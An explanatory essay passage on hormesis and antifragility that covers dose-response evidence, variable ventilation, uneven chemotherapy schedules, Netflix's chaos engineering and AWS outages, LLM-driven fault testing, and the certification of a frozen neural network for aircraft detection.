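Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has spent decades collecting dose-response curves. Across more than ten thousand hormetic curves, most peak responses were only 30–60% above the untreated group's, and the vast majority were less than double. The helpful doses typically extend 10- to 20-fold below the toxic threshold, according to *Hormesis: induction by Aloe vera extracts and individual constituents* (2026), but the range is often wider than 50-fold and occasionally wider than 1,000-fold. In the typical case, a poison that starts to harm a plant at 100 units might help it at doses from about 5 or 10 units up to that threshold.

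Gains this small are hard to tell from chance, and researchers disagree about how common they are. Calabrese and Baldwin examined 668 dose responses from 195 articles and classed 37% as hormetic. Mushak (2009), in *Ad hoc and Fast Forward*, objected to searching old studies with unvalidated criteria instead of running new experiments to test for hormesis. Mushak also put the share at 11%, but Calabrese (2010) replied in *Hormesis: Calabrese Responds* that this figure was calculated with the wrong denominator.

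The criteria for calling a curve hormetic probably matter more than the denominator. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, point out that a curve could qualify if three low doses each differed from the control by 10%, even if none of the differences was statistically significant. A fall from 20 tumours per 100 animals to 18 is a 10% change, and in a group of 20 animals, a fall from three tumours to two is a 33% change.

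Adding up different effects can also produce a misleading U-shaped curve. In one study, rats given the dioxin TCDD developed more tumours in the liver, lung and some other organs, and fewer in the pituitary, uterus and several others. No single organ had a U-shaped curve, but the tumour total did, which Calabrese presented as hormetic.

Calabrese and Mattson have a better argument, based on a set of 253 chemicals. If low doses did nothing, chance would put about as many results above the untreated group as below it. Instead, the whole distribution shifted upward, which is hard to explain as noise in individual results. They accept that the same analysis implies somewhat inflated estimates of the maximum gain. Bondy considers two-directional responses indisputably common, but warns that people can stretch "hormesis" to cover almost any successful adaptation. Bondy also warns that some of the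 field's most prolific authors have taken money from polluting industries.

### From the laboratory to regulation

A low dose that improves one function may damage another. Cadmium is a standard example of a hormetic agent, partly because low doses seemed to reduce testicular tumours in a study of rats. That reduction was not statistically significant, and rats in the same study developed significantly more prostate tumours within the same range of doses.

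People also differ in how much they take in. Relative to body weight, children breathe three times as much air as adults and drink up to seven times as much water. Exposures to different chemicals can also add up. Thayer and colleagues cite Calabrese's own estimate that the benefit peaks, on average, at a fifth of the highest dose without observed harm. Five chemicals that act in the same way, each at its best dose, could therefore add up to the equivalent of that highest dose.

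Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, argued that hormetic curves appear to be more common than the ones regulators rely on, and explored what this would mean for risk assessment. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2006), in *Hormesis: A New Religion?*, replied that adopting hormetic curves would raise the values in cancer risk assessments 100- to 200-fold. Even if all of Calabrese's numbers are right, delivering a benefit is harder in practice than preventing harm, because regulators would have to keep everyone's exposure within a narrow range instead of just below a ceiling.

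Radiation is the most contested case. Most radiation rules assume the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. Bondy cites experiments in which dogs that inhaled a little plutonium had fewer lung tumours than untreated dogs. The human evidence is less encouraging. Thayer and colleagues attribute one apparent protective effect of household radon to a failure to account for smoking, and large studies of nuclear workers suggest that low doses do raise cancer risk, as Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

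In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to stop requiring nuclear operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Operators would no longer have to reduce public doses already below 25 millirem a year, though the limit of 100 would remain. Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (2026) accuses the commission of treating exposure as good for people. That seems to overstate the role of hormesis, which the proposal names only once, according to ANS's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The commission kept the linear model and calculated that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, whereas a hormetic model could have predicted a fall in risk.

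### Variability around the best dose

Suppose a poison affects a plant's growth as follows, where an untreated plant's growth is 100. H is the detection rule from the porcelain-cup section, with steps of one unit.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 104 | 120 | 136 | 140 | 130 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| H | | +6 | 0 | −6 | −7 | −10 | −5 | +7.5 | +7.5 | |

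The best dose is 4, which raises growth from 100 to 140. If half the plants get 3 and half get 5, the average dose is still 4, but average growth falls to 133. If half get nothing and half get 8, growth averages 67.5, far below the 100 reached without poison.

At the peak of the curve, every other dose is worse, so any variation around it lowers the average. A plant at its best dose therefore benefits from the poison but is harmed by variation in the dose. The analogy with antifragility fails here, at least on Taleb's mathematical definition, because the curve bends downward where the stressor helps most.

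Varying the dose does help when the average is 1, where the curve is just starting to climb. Giving half the plants no poison and the other half a dose of 2 raises average growth from 104 to 110, although a steady dose of 4 would be better. Varying the dose also helps at averages of 7 and 8, because the poison has already done most of its damage at those levels.

Taleb and West try to reconcile the two ideas by proposing that hormesis may correspond to a "fitness dose", an ideal spread of doses over time rather than one steady level. One of their examples is a 24-hour fast every week. If a body needs time to recover, fasting for one day in seven could well be better than eating a seventh less every day. But the benefit would then depend on the order and timing of the doses, which a curve with one value for each dose cannot represent.

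### Ventilators that vary each breath

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone. In an injured lung, some air sacs have collapsed. Low pressure delivers little air, but as the pressure rises, the sacs open and each extra unit of pressure delivers more. Near the lung's limit, extra pressure adds less and less air. The curve of volume against pressure is therefore S-shaped, convex at the bottom and concave at the top.

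In an invented example, a ventilator delivers 150, 250 and 450 millilitres of air at pressures of 10, 15 and 20 centimetres of water. A steady pressure of 15 gives 250 millilitres per breath, while alternating between 10 and 20 gives an average of 300, which is 20% more air at the same average pressure. The effect reverses at higher pressures. If pressures of 25, 30 and 35 deliver 600, 700 and 740 millilitres, alternating between 25 and 35 gives an average of 670, compared with 700 at a steady 30.

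Brewster, Graham and Mutch made this argument in 2005 using Jensen's inequality, as Mutch, Graham and colleagues recall in *Variable ventilation and Jensen's inequality* (2016). Doctors often treat injured lungs with small breaths to protect them. The modelling in *Mathematical modelling to centre low tidal volumes following acute lung injury* (2005) indicates that these settings keep the lung on the convex part of the curve, so these should be the patients who can benefit from noise.

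*Variable versus conventional lung protective mechanical ventilation during open abdominal surgery* recounts a laboratory finding that fits this explanation well. Variation copied from natural breathing and plain random variation of the same amount had similar effects on lung function. Jensen's inequality predicts this, because the average depends on how often each pressure occurs and not on the order. Other mechanisms may contribute. *Rationale and study design of ViPS*, the plan for a trial in several countries, lists the reopening of collapsed parts of the lung and the release of surfactant, a substance that helps keep air sacs open. If a deep breath opens a sac that then stays open, the lung would benefit from that exposure during later breaths too.

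The evidence from patients is more limited. Boker and colleagues compared variable and conventional ventilation in 41 people having surgery on the abdominal aorta. Variable ventilation seemed to improve oxygen levels and make the lungs easier to inflate, but the trial didn't report clinical outcomes. The studies in the 2017 review *Variable mechanical ventilation* had between 13 and 162 participants.

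*Short-term effects of noisy pressure support ventilation* (2013) tested a gentler mode, in which the machine assists breaths that the patient starts. Noise caused no adverse events and helped the machine's timing match the patient's breathing, but gas exchange was no better than with conventional support. The patients had mild to moderate respiratory failure and received the noisy mode only briefly, so the trial could show little beyond short-term safety. *Should we breathe quiet or noisy?* (2014), a commentary on the trial, advised against adopting noisy ventilation until large trials had shown a clinical benefit. The ViPS trial was designed to measure one such benefit, a shorter time to wean patients off the ventilator.

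The case for a benefit from variability is much stronger for variable ventilation than for hormesis, because the control gets the same average pressure without the variation. The case is strongest for the volume of air and weakest for recovery. The worst harm would be injury from a breath that overstretches the lung, and one can limit that risk directly. In *Effects of Different Levels of Variability and Pressure Support Ventilation* (2021), the ventilator drew its pressures from a bell curve but cut off anything more than three standard deviations from the mean.

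### Uneven doses of cancer drugs

Oncologists usually give fixed doses at regular intervals. Taleb and West propose looking at the shape of the dose-response curve first. A doctor could replace two equal doses with one of 120% and one of 80%, or one of 140% and one of 60%, keeping the total the same.

They model a drug's effect with the Hill function, an S-shaped curve common in pharmacology. If the maximum effect is 100, the effect of a dose x is

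100 / (1 + (C/x)ⁿ)

where C is the dose that produces half the maximum effect and n sets how steep the curve is. For n above 1, the curve bends upward below the dose

x* = C × ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^(1/n)

and downward above it. With C = 10 and n = 4, the change comes at a dose of about 8.8. Here is the average effect on either side of it:

| Average dose | Two equal doses | 120%, then 80% | 140%, then 60% |
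|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| 15 | 83.5 | 79.4 | 67.4 |

At an average dose of 5, the most uneven schedule produces about 70% more effect than a steady dose does, but at an average of 15 it reduces the effect by about a fifth. A steady dose of 15 is still far more effective than any schedule averaging 5, so uneven dosing matters mainly when side effects limit the total.

But side effects have their own dose-response curve. If a high dose harms the patient disproportionately, the extra harm may cancel the gain against the tumour. Taleb and West cite studies in which breaks between high doses made them tolerable. They also cite animal experiments in which weekly doses of drugs that block EGFR, a receptor involved in tumour growth, shrank tumours more than daily doses with the same total. Comparing schedules with the same total dose is the right way to test for a benefit from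 variability, although it doesn't show whether the shape of the dose-response curve caused the benefit.

If a tumour contains both sensitive and resistant cells, its dose-response curve can switch between convex and concave several times rather than once, so a schedule that works at one dose may backfire at a slightly higher one. Taleb and West awkwardly call cancer cells "antifragile" when uneven dosing suppresses them more, even though the treatment gains from the variability and the tumour is harmed.

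### What an AI equivalent of hormesis would need

To show overshooting hormesis, an AI system would need a stressor, a range of low doses that leaves it better off than no dose, and a mechanism that builds more capacity than the stress required. *Antifragile control systems in neuronal processing* (2025) calls such a mechanism "redundant overcompensation". A frozen model doesn't change, so the mechanism would have to be in the training process or in the engineers' work. Noise during training might still help at low doses without overshoot, much as direct stimulation does in a cell.

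The dispute over Calabrese's surveys is a useful guide to testing this. Researchers would train otherwise identical models at zero, several low doses and a few high ones, with repeated runs at each, because random variation between runs can hide a small peak or look like one. They would choose the main measure of performance in advance and check others for hidden damage, as with cadmium. To find out whether the system overcompensates, they would test every model under more stress than any of the low-dose models were trained on. A model that had only adjusted to its training dose would not necessarily perform well under the stronger one.

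## Cloud services that are broken on purpose

Chaos engineering means injecting faults into a working computer system to find its weaknesses before they cause an outage. Its supporters often call the resulting software antifragile. The practice resembles hormesis, since small doses of harm may lead to lasting extra protection. In most companies, though, the protection comes from engineers who read the results and rewrite the code.

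Netflix made the practice famous. After the company moved from its own data centre to Amazon's cloud, individual servers disappeared more often, and engineers had to restore the service in the middle of the night. By 2011 they had written Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when people are around to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all Netflix engineers came to design their services to survive the loss of a server "as a matter of course".

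Netflix later added larger exercises, such as Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of a whole Amazon region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Netflix can't switch off a region, so its engineers act as if one had failed and redirect its traffic elsewhere.

### How a chaos experiment works

Netflix consists of many small programs, called services, that each do one job. The bookmarks service remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, even if the film starts from the beginning. Netflix can test this in six steps, as Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe:

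1. Define normal behaviour. Netflix's main measure is the number of videos that viewers successfully start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern.
2. State a hypothesis. Here it is that viewers will start videos at the usual rate even when bookmarks fails.
3. Limit the damage. Tests run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and stop automatically if too many viewers have trouble.
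4. Inject the fault. The test software picks 1% of viewers at random and makes every bookmarks request for them return an error. Another 1%, the control group, get normal service from an identical set of servers.
5. Compare the two groups. If the first group starts noticeably fewer videos, the hypothesis is wrong.
6. Repair any weakness, and repeat the test as the software changes.

These tests run on the live service because nobody can reproduce all of Netflix in a laboratory. They also exercise code that otherwise rarely runs. Programmers mostly test the case where everything works, but Basiri and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

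One experiment delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. The program that relied on those replies had a fixed pool of workers, and each worker waited for its reply before taking another request. For example, a pool of ten workers can handle 100 requests a second if each reply takes 100 milliseconds, but only ten if each takes a full second. In the experiment, all the workers were soon waiting, and the program rejected new requests and fell back on a default response. The time limit for a reply was much longer than replies normally took, so the engineers shortened it.

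A successful test shows only that the system can handle the fault the engineers injected. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped well. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a fault the test tool could not imitate.

The tests can also do harm. *Chaos Engineering*, Cameron's article for the IEEE Computer Society, describes how Chaos Monkey shut down a server whose settings someone had patched by hand. Amazon supplied a replacement without the patch, which caused an incident. Netflix's engineers argue that a well-run experiment should do orders of magnitude less harm than the outage it prevents. Taleb's king follows the same logic when he throws pebbles at his son instead of the stone. But the harm from a prevented outage can only be estimated, because the outage never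 happened.

Limiting the damage is one of the ten concepts that *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) draws from 50 blog posts and similar sources by practitioners. It was not among the four principles that Netflix first published. Of the 50 sources, 32 came from vendors' websites, so the review is better evidence of how the industry describes chaos engineering than of how well it works.

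### An outage that Netflix had rehearsed

On 20 September 2015, a brief network fault disrupted DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in northern Virginia. Its storage servers had to get lists of the data they were responsible for from a central service. Customers had adopted a new feature that made these lists much longer, and many now arrived too late. The affected servers stopped accepting customers' requests and kept requesting their lists, which kept the central service overloaded. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* reports that about 55% of customers' requests failed. Errors fell to a level most customers could work with after about four and a half hours.

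More than 20 other Amazon services had problems, and users of Airbnb, Tinder and Netflix reported trouble. Netflix redirected its traffic to another region, a manoeuvre it rehearsed about once a month with Chaos Kong. A Netflix spokesman said the company had avoided any "significant impact" (Heath, 2015, *AWS outage*).

The rehearsals probably helped, but the episode can't show how much, because Netflix also kept full copies of its data in several regions. This added about 25% to its costs, according to Adrian Cockcroft, a former Netflix architect. A company with the same copies but no rehearsals would be the right comparison. It might have switched regions just as quickly or discovered that morning that the switch didn't work.

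### The case for calling the software antifragile

Monperrus (2014) argues in *Principles of Antifragile Software* that software can itself be antifragile. A program that learns from each fault, or that writes and applies patches to its own code while running, is better after the errors than before. Software that only detects its own errors doesn't qualify, because encountering more errors doesn't make it better at detecting them. Software that responds to every fault in the same fixed way doesn't qualify either.

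Monperrus also considers software antifragile if it injects faults into itself, because regular use keeps the error-handling code from decaying. The idea predates Netflix. In 1975, Yau and Cheung proposed adding fake "ghost planes" to an air traffic control system. If the ghosts all landed safely, people could trust the system with real planes.

The argument about fault injection is weaker than the one about self-repair. Monperrus gives three benefits of injecting faults, all of which are changes in people: engineers take recovery seriously, gain confidence in it, and learn how the system behaves. Monperrus accepts this and attributes the improvement to the faults' effect on "the engineering ecosystem", not purely to the faults themselves.

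A similar ambiguity affects the Resilient Systems Model, which Flowerday, Tilbury and Higgs (2024) proposed in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Uncertainty* to classify how systems respond to cyberattacks and other disruption. Its five classes are fragile, reliable, robust, recovery and antifragile, and "recovery" roughly matches "resilient" in the four-way list. They recommend controlled experiments to help organisations move towards the antifragile class. Two years later, Flowerday and colleagues warned against confusing chaos engineering, the method, with antifragility, the result. They call the first "the verb" and the second "the noun", and point out that a system can go through chaos engineering and remain only robust or resilient.

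Even researchers trying to build antifragile software agree that testing isn't enough. *Towards antifragility of cloud systems* (Botros, Al-Qora'n and Al-Said Ahmad, 2024) proposes a framework that combines chaos tests with adaptation. In an article for Stuff (2024), the team describes intensifying the faults step by step until they found the system's maximum stress point. Performance and availability fell during the tests. The tests revealed problems that ordinary performance measurements had missed, but any gain had to come from the changes made afterwards.

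### Two places to draw the boundary

If the system is only the running code, it doesn't benefit from being broken on purpose. When Chaos Monkey shuts down a server, the other servers take over its work and a replacement starts, but the code stays the same. As with automatic scaling, a copy that had never been disturbed would do equally well next time. The code is robust if viewers notice nothing, and resilient if the service gets worse and then recovers. Code that patches itself would be an exception, provided that its patches also helped against new faults.

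A benefit from exposure to failures is much more plausible if we count the engineers as part of the system. Shutdowns revealed weak services, engineers redesigned them, and the new versions survived later shutdowns. Both the stressor (lost servers and slow or failed replies) and the measure (videos started) are clear. The limits on each experiment reduce the worst loss, though they can't rule out an accident.

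In a Netflix experiment, the control group uses the same code without the fault, so the comparison shows how well the current version tolerates that fault. There is no such control for testing whether the company has gained from years of faults, which would require a second Netflix that had run fewer tests. Comparing Netflix before and after Chaos Monkey would be weaker evidence, because its engineers change the system hundreds of times a day for other reasons.

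Those changes also make any gain fade, as the protection from a low dose of radiation does. A service that passed an experiment last year may have acquired a new dependency since, so Basiri and colleagues want experiments to repeat automatically. AI may make each result go out of date sooner. In *Adapt or Drift* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the engineering leader Andrew Hatch describes a significant increase in the code changes that teams have to manage, and warns that organisations can drift towards failure while appearing to operate normally.

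"Antifragile" is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about a company like Netflix, but a misleading description of most of the code that it runs.

### Language models that run the tests

A third boundary is possible if software does the engineers' part. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, which uses language models for the whole cycle. The models define normal behaviour, choose a fault and write scripts that check the result. If a check fails, the models rewrite the system's configuration and run the experiment again. ChaosEater works on systems built with Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running programs across many machines.

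The researchers planted one weakness in each of two systems and ran ChaosEater five times on each:

| | Small web server | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 2 | 29 |
| Planted weakness | Never restarts after a crash | One copy of the front end, two of everything else |
| Correct repairs | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| Time per cycle | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cost per cycle | $0.21 | $0.84 |

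Here anyone can easily make the comparison that Netflix lacks, by keeping a copy of the original configuration and giving it the same test. The repaired version passes the test that the original fails, so in a narrow sense the code and its repairer together benefit from exposure to stress, with no engineer involved during the cycle.

ChaosEater retests its repairs with essentially the same fault, so a pass is little evidence of how the system would handle other faults. In the one run without a repair, the shop passed the experiment the models had designed, and the planted weakness stayed in place. The language models are frozen, so they don't improve, and ChaosEater doesn't use the findings of one cycle to plan the next. Kikuta and colleagues restrict it to development environments for security reasons, so its mistakes can't affect customers. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024,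 and current models would probably do better.

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code, can also add recovery mechanisms to existing programs. In *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications* (2026), agents based on three models tried to add checkpoint/restart to 16 scientific programs. This feature makes a program resilient in the narrow sense, because the program regularly saves its progress and can continue from the last save after a crash. The agents succeeded in 41 of 48 combinations of program and model, without human help.

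Other researchers inject faults into the AI agents themselves. *MA-Mesh* (2026) adapts Chaos Monkey to teams of agents: some tests kill an agent partway through a task, others corrupt its instructions or its inputs and outputs, and a compound test combines them all. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults into the outside tools that agents call. It models these faults on incidents from 1,774 code repositories, and concludes that larger scale doesn't bring fault tolerance. Red teams run a similar cycle of attack and repair on AI models.

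Most chaos testing is still much simpler. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,410 faults in open-source projects that use chaos tools. Network faults and server shutdowns made up 75% of them, and faults inside the application made up less than 3%.

### Safeguards and repairs that cause outages

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB failed again in northern Virginia, this time because of automation that Amazon had designed for resilience. Customers' programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses. One Amazon program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another, the Enactor, put the lists into effect, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

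AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to an unlucky sequence of events. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the live one, then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old list, which was now live, removing every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

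They restored the addresses in under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14, partly because of another safeguard. Amazon's health checks detect broken equipment and take it out of service. New servers had started before their network settings arrived, so healthy equipment failed the checks and the system removed capacity that customers needed. The connection errors ended after engineers turned off automatic removal.

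Another reason resembles the 2015 outage. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them and tried to restore them all. The attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries made the queue longer. In both years, engineers had to hold back requests before the system could recover. After 2015, Amazon added capacity to DynamoDB, monitored it more closely and made requests less frequent. But ten years later, the server manager had no established procedure for recovering from a similar overload. Even within one company, it seems hard to make repairs that also help with new failures.

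A chaos experiment might have caught the original fault, but only if it had slowed one Enactor long enough for another to finish its work and clean up. Amazon switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove, and to add tests of the server manager's recovery. The automation was conventional software, and AWS's explanation does not involve AI.

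A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of AI more directly. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November, and two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Problems at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed within days. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and several of the companies saw no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack.

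Of these outages, only the NSA's has a reported connection to AI, and it is indirect. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, then failed to restart as expected. The agency said that its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account. The patching also caused limited outages and delays elsewhere.

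Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing that summer, and said AI or agents did not cause the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

Leaving the PHP flaws open would have been dangerous too, since attackers could have used them. Organisations can contain a bad repair much as Netflix contains an experiment, by installing it on a small share of machines first and stopping if those machines don't come back online.

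## A frozen neural network in an aircraft

Aircraft makers have far less freedom than Netflix to change their software, because a regulator approves one version and the aircraft flies with that version. A neural network on board would normally be frozen, so it is a good case for examining what a fixed model can do under stress.

The Swiss start-up Daedalean has proposed a network of this kind. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a system that uses computer vision to detect other aircraft, and a ten-month study in which Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed ways to certify machine learning for safety-critical use. This section uses a simplified, hypothetical version in which a camera in the nose sends images to a network with fixed parameters, which reports whether another aircraft is in view.

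### Four zones

The white paper on certified systems by Delseny and colleagues divides a machine-learning component's operating conditions into four zones. In the normal zone, the component delivers the expected service. In the robustness zone, conditions are worse than normal but the component still works. In the resilience zone, the component fails, but other parts of the system prevent a wider failure. In the fourth zone, the whole system fails.

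Suppose that haze is the stressor and that the measure is the percentage of nearby aircraft noticed in time. A monitor checks the images and asks the pilot to take over the lookout when they become too poor. With invented numbers, the zones could look like this:

| Haze level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | Normal | Robustness | Resilience | Failure | Failure |
| Network alone | 98 | 96 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
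| Network, monitor and pilot | 98 | 96 | 92 | 30 | 12 |

The monitor and pilot help a great deal at level 2, but they only delay the steep fall. The whole system's performance drops by 62 points between levels 2 and 3. Engineers who underestimate how thick the haze can get will have little warning of this drop. Taleb and Douady saw the same danger in bridges and banks built to withstand a fixed level of stress.

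A detector that stays safe at level 2 is only fault-tolerant. To be resilient in the narrower sense of recovering, its network must also resume detection when the haze clears. Delseny and colleagues list returning from an abnormal operating mode among the unsolved problems for machine learning.

Finding the edges of the zones is also hard. Delseny and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets for two standard image collections, following the original methods closely. Leading models' accuracy still fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other. The researchers suspected small differences in how people had labelled the images. If so, the normal zone can be smaller than we would infer from a good test score, even without haze.

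### What local robustness requires

Local robustness is the requirement that small changes to one particular input leave the answer unchanged:

f(x + r) = f(x) for every r with ‖r‖ < ε

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and f(x) is the network's output. r is the change to the pixels, ‖r‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the limit on that size.

There are several ways to measure the size of the change r. If an image has three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and noise turns them into 102, 149 and 200, then r is (2, −1, 0). The largest change is 2, the changes add up to 3 ignoring their signs, and the number of altered pixels is 2. A network may be robust by one of these measures and not by another.

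Suppose ε is 3 and the measure is the largest change to any pixel. If pixel values are whole numbers, each pixel can change by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, which gives 125 versions of the three-pixel image. An image with a million pixels has about 5 to the power of 1,000,000 versions, so nobody can test them all.

One alternative is to search for the smallest change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Delseny and colleagues reproduce a well-known one from 2014, in which noise too faint for people to see made a network classify a picture as an ostrich. Such images complicate the simple division into zones, because a failure can lie right next to a normal input. If the search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. According to the white paper, new attacks had broken each published defence within a few weeks.

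The other approach is mathematical proof. Some tools track a range of pixel values through the network and check that every answer is the same. They never verify a network that violates the requirement, but they may fail to verify one that meets it, because they overestimate the ranges. In 2021 the tools worked mostly on small networks.

Engineers can also limit how quickly the network's scores may change. Suppose the network gives "aircraft" a score of 0.8 and "no aircraft" 0.2, and its design prevents either score from changing by more than three times the size of r. The gap of 0.6 can then shrink by at most six times the size of r, so the answer can't flip if r is smaller than 0.1. This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But Delseny and colleagues also cite work showing a trade-off between robustness to attacks and ordinary accuracy.

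Even a proof of local robustness is a limited result, because it shows only that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. A network that answers "no aircraft" to every image passes this test. Keeping the same answer can also be wrong. A distant aircraft may cover only a few pixels, so a change that counts as small because it alters few pixels could erase the aircraft, and the right answer would then be different.

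### Monitors, backups and the pilot

The resilience zone depends on another part of the system detecting that the network has failed. A monitor can compare the images arriving in flight with the training images and raise an alert when they differ too much. Another kind of monitor records patterns of activity inside the network during training and later flags unfamiliar ones. Delseny and colleagues described both methods as research topics without guaranteed reliability. In one study they cite, models built to recognise unfamiliar data sometimes rated such data as very likely to belong to the training data.

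False alarms are also a problem. If the camera delivers ten images a second and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, the pilot gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real failures.

Redundancy, or having more than one component do the same job, is a standard safeguard in aviation. A disagreement between two networks reveals an error, so the system can switch to a safe state. If there is a third network, the system can take the majority answer and keep working. Redundancy helps less when the networks fail together. Suppose each of three networks misses one aircraft in 100. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only about 3 aircraft in 10,000. If half of each network's misses come from a shared cause, such as glare, the vote misses about 51 in 10,000, which is roughly half as many as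 a single network misses.

Engineers therefore try to make the copies dissimilar. Delseny and colleagues suggest varying the training data, the type of model, the software framework, the sensors or the hardware. Each variation protects against different faults. Separate computers help when a chip fails, but they don't help if gliders are missing from every training set. Real dissimilarity is hard to achieve because engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks where no conventional method performs as well.

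A less capable fallback may still be good enough for safety. In one design for controllers, a decision block watches for errors and switches from the neural network to a simpler controller that engineers can verify more thoroughly. For a vision system, the fallback may have to be the pilot, who must then quickly understand the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the network couldn't solve and the actions available. Delseny and colleagues argue that the pilot doesn't need to understand the network's internal logic, and that explaining it could even be counterproductive when the pilot must react fast.

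Haze also affects the pilot's view, so the camera and its fallback share a weakness. Haze would not affect a radio receiver, but the receiver would miss aircraft that don't transmit.

### How far the verdict on antifragility reaches

Delseny and colleagues wrote that they knew of no current AI model that was antifragile in Taleb's sense. They also considered claims that some software design methods are antifragile, and that stochastic learning, which uses randomness during training, is an example of antifragile design. They judged these claims, "at least for the time being", to be "either debatable or incomplete". But they agreed that engineers should try to build more antifragile systems in the long run.

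The white paper covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Part of the verdict follows from that restriction alone, because a frozen model doesn't change and so can't benefit from exposure. The restriction doesn't rule out a benefit from dose, and whether any fixed network does better on slightly noisy images than on clean ones has to be tested.

As a judgment about benefiting from variability, the verdict is too strict under Taleb's literal definition, which requires only a convex stretch. The network in the haze table has one near its floor, with H at +15 at level 3, where the network alone misses four aircraft out of five. Classifier P in the porcelain-cup section has a similar stretch. The verdict makes more sense if antifragility also requires a limit on the worst losses, as it does in Taleb and Douady's full definition, because the worst loss here is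 a mid-air collision.

The phrase "any current AI models" also covers more than the white paper does. Delseny and colleagues excluded reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and models that keep learning in operation. For those systems, the verdict is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a well-informed group knew of no example in early 2021.

The system could still gain from exposure if its boundary were widened to include the engineers who retrain the network. They could collect the images that the monitor rejected, label them and train a new version. Delseny and colleagues suggest that adding examples from slightly outside a model's domain can make it more robust. If this worked, haze level 2 might move from the resilience zone to the robustness zone. A fair test would compare the new version with one given the same amount of extra training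 on ordinary images, and would run both on hazy flights that neither had seen.

### Why certification favours frozen models

Tests and proofs are evidence about a network with particular parameters. If the network changes its parameters after approval, the engineers' tests were of a different network, and a proof of local robustness no longer applies. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 500 different detectors, and a test of one would be uncertain evidence about the others.

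Learning from new data in flight would also change what the network is supposed to do, without anyone's approval. Engineers can't completely define what an aircraft looks like in an image, so they rely on training data to fill the gap. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset must count as part of the network's specification.

Watching the network in service cannot replace this evidence when failures must be extremely rare. In aviation, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operating hours, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article by the drone website 120mAGL. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach that many hours.

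The case for allowing approved updates is that a frozen network's surroundings keep changing. New kinds of drone appear, cameras age, and airlines open routes over unfamiliar landscapes. These changes, known as distribution shift, can make an approved network less safe even though its parameters stay the same. If updates were forbidden, the original test results would still describe the network in use, but they would become less relevant to the conditions it flies in.

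In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) allows for updates. It describes assurance as a task that lasts for a system's whole life and includes change management in the evidence that authorities should consider. It also suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance and data drift after deployment.

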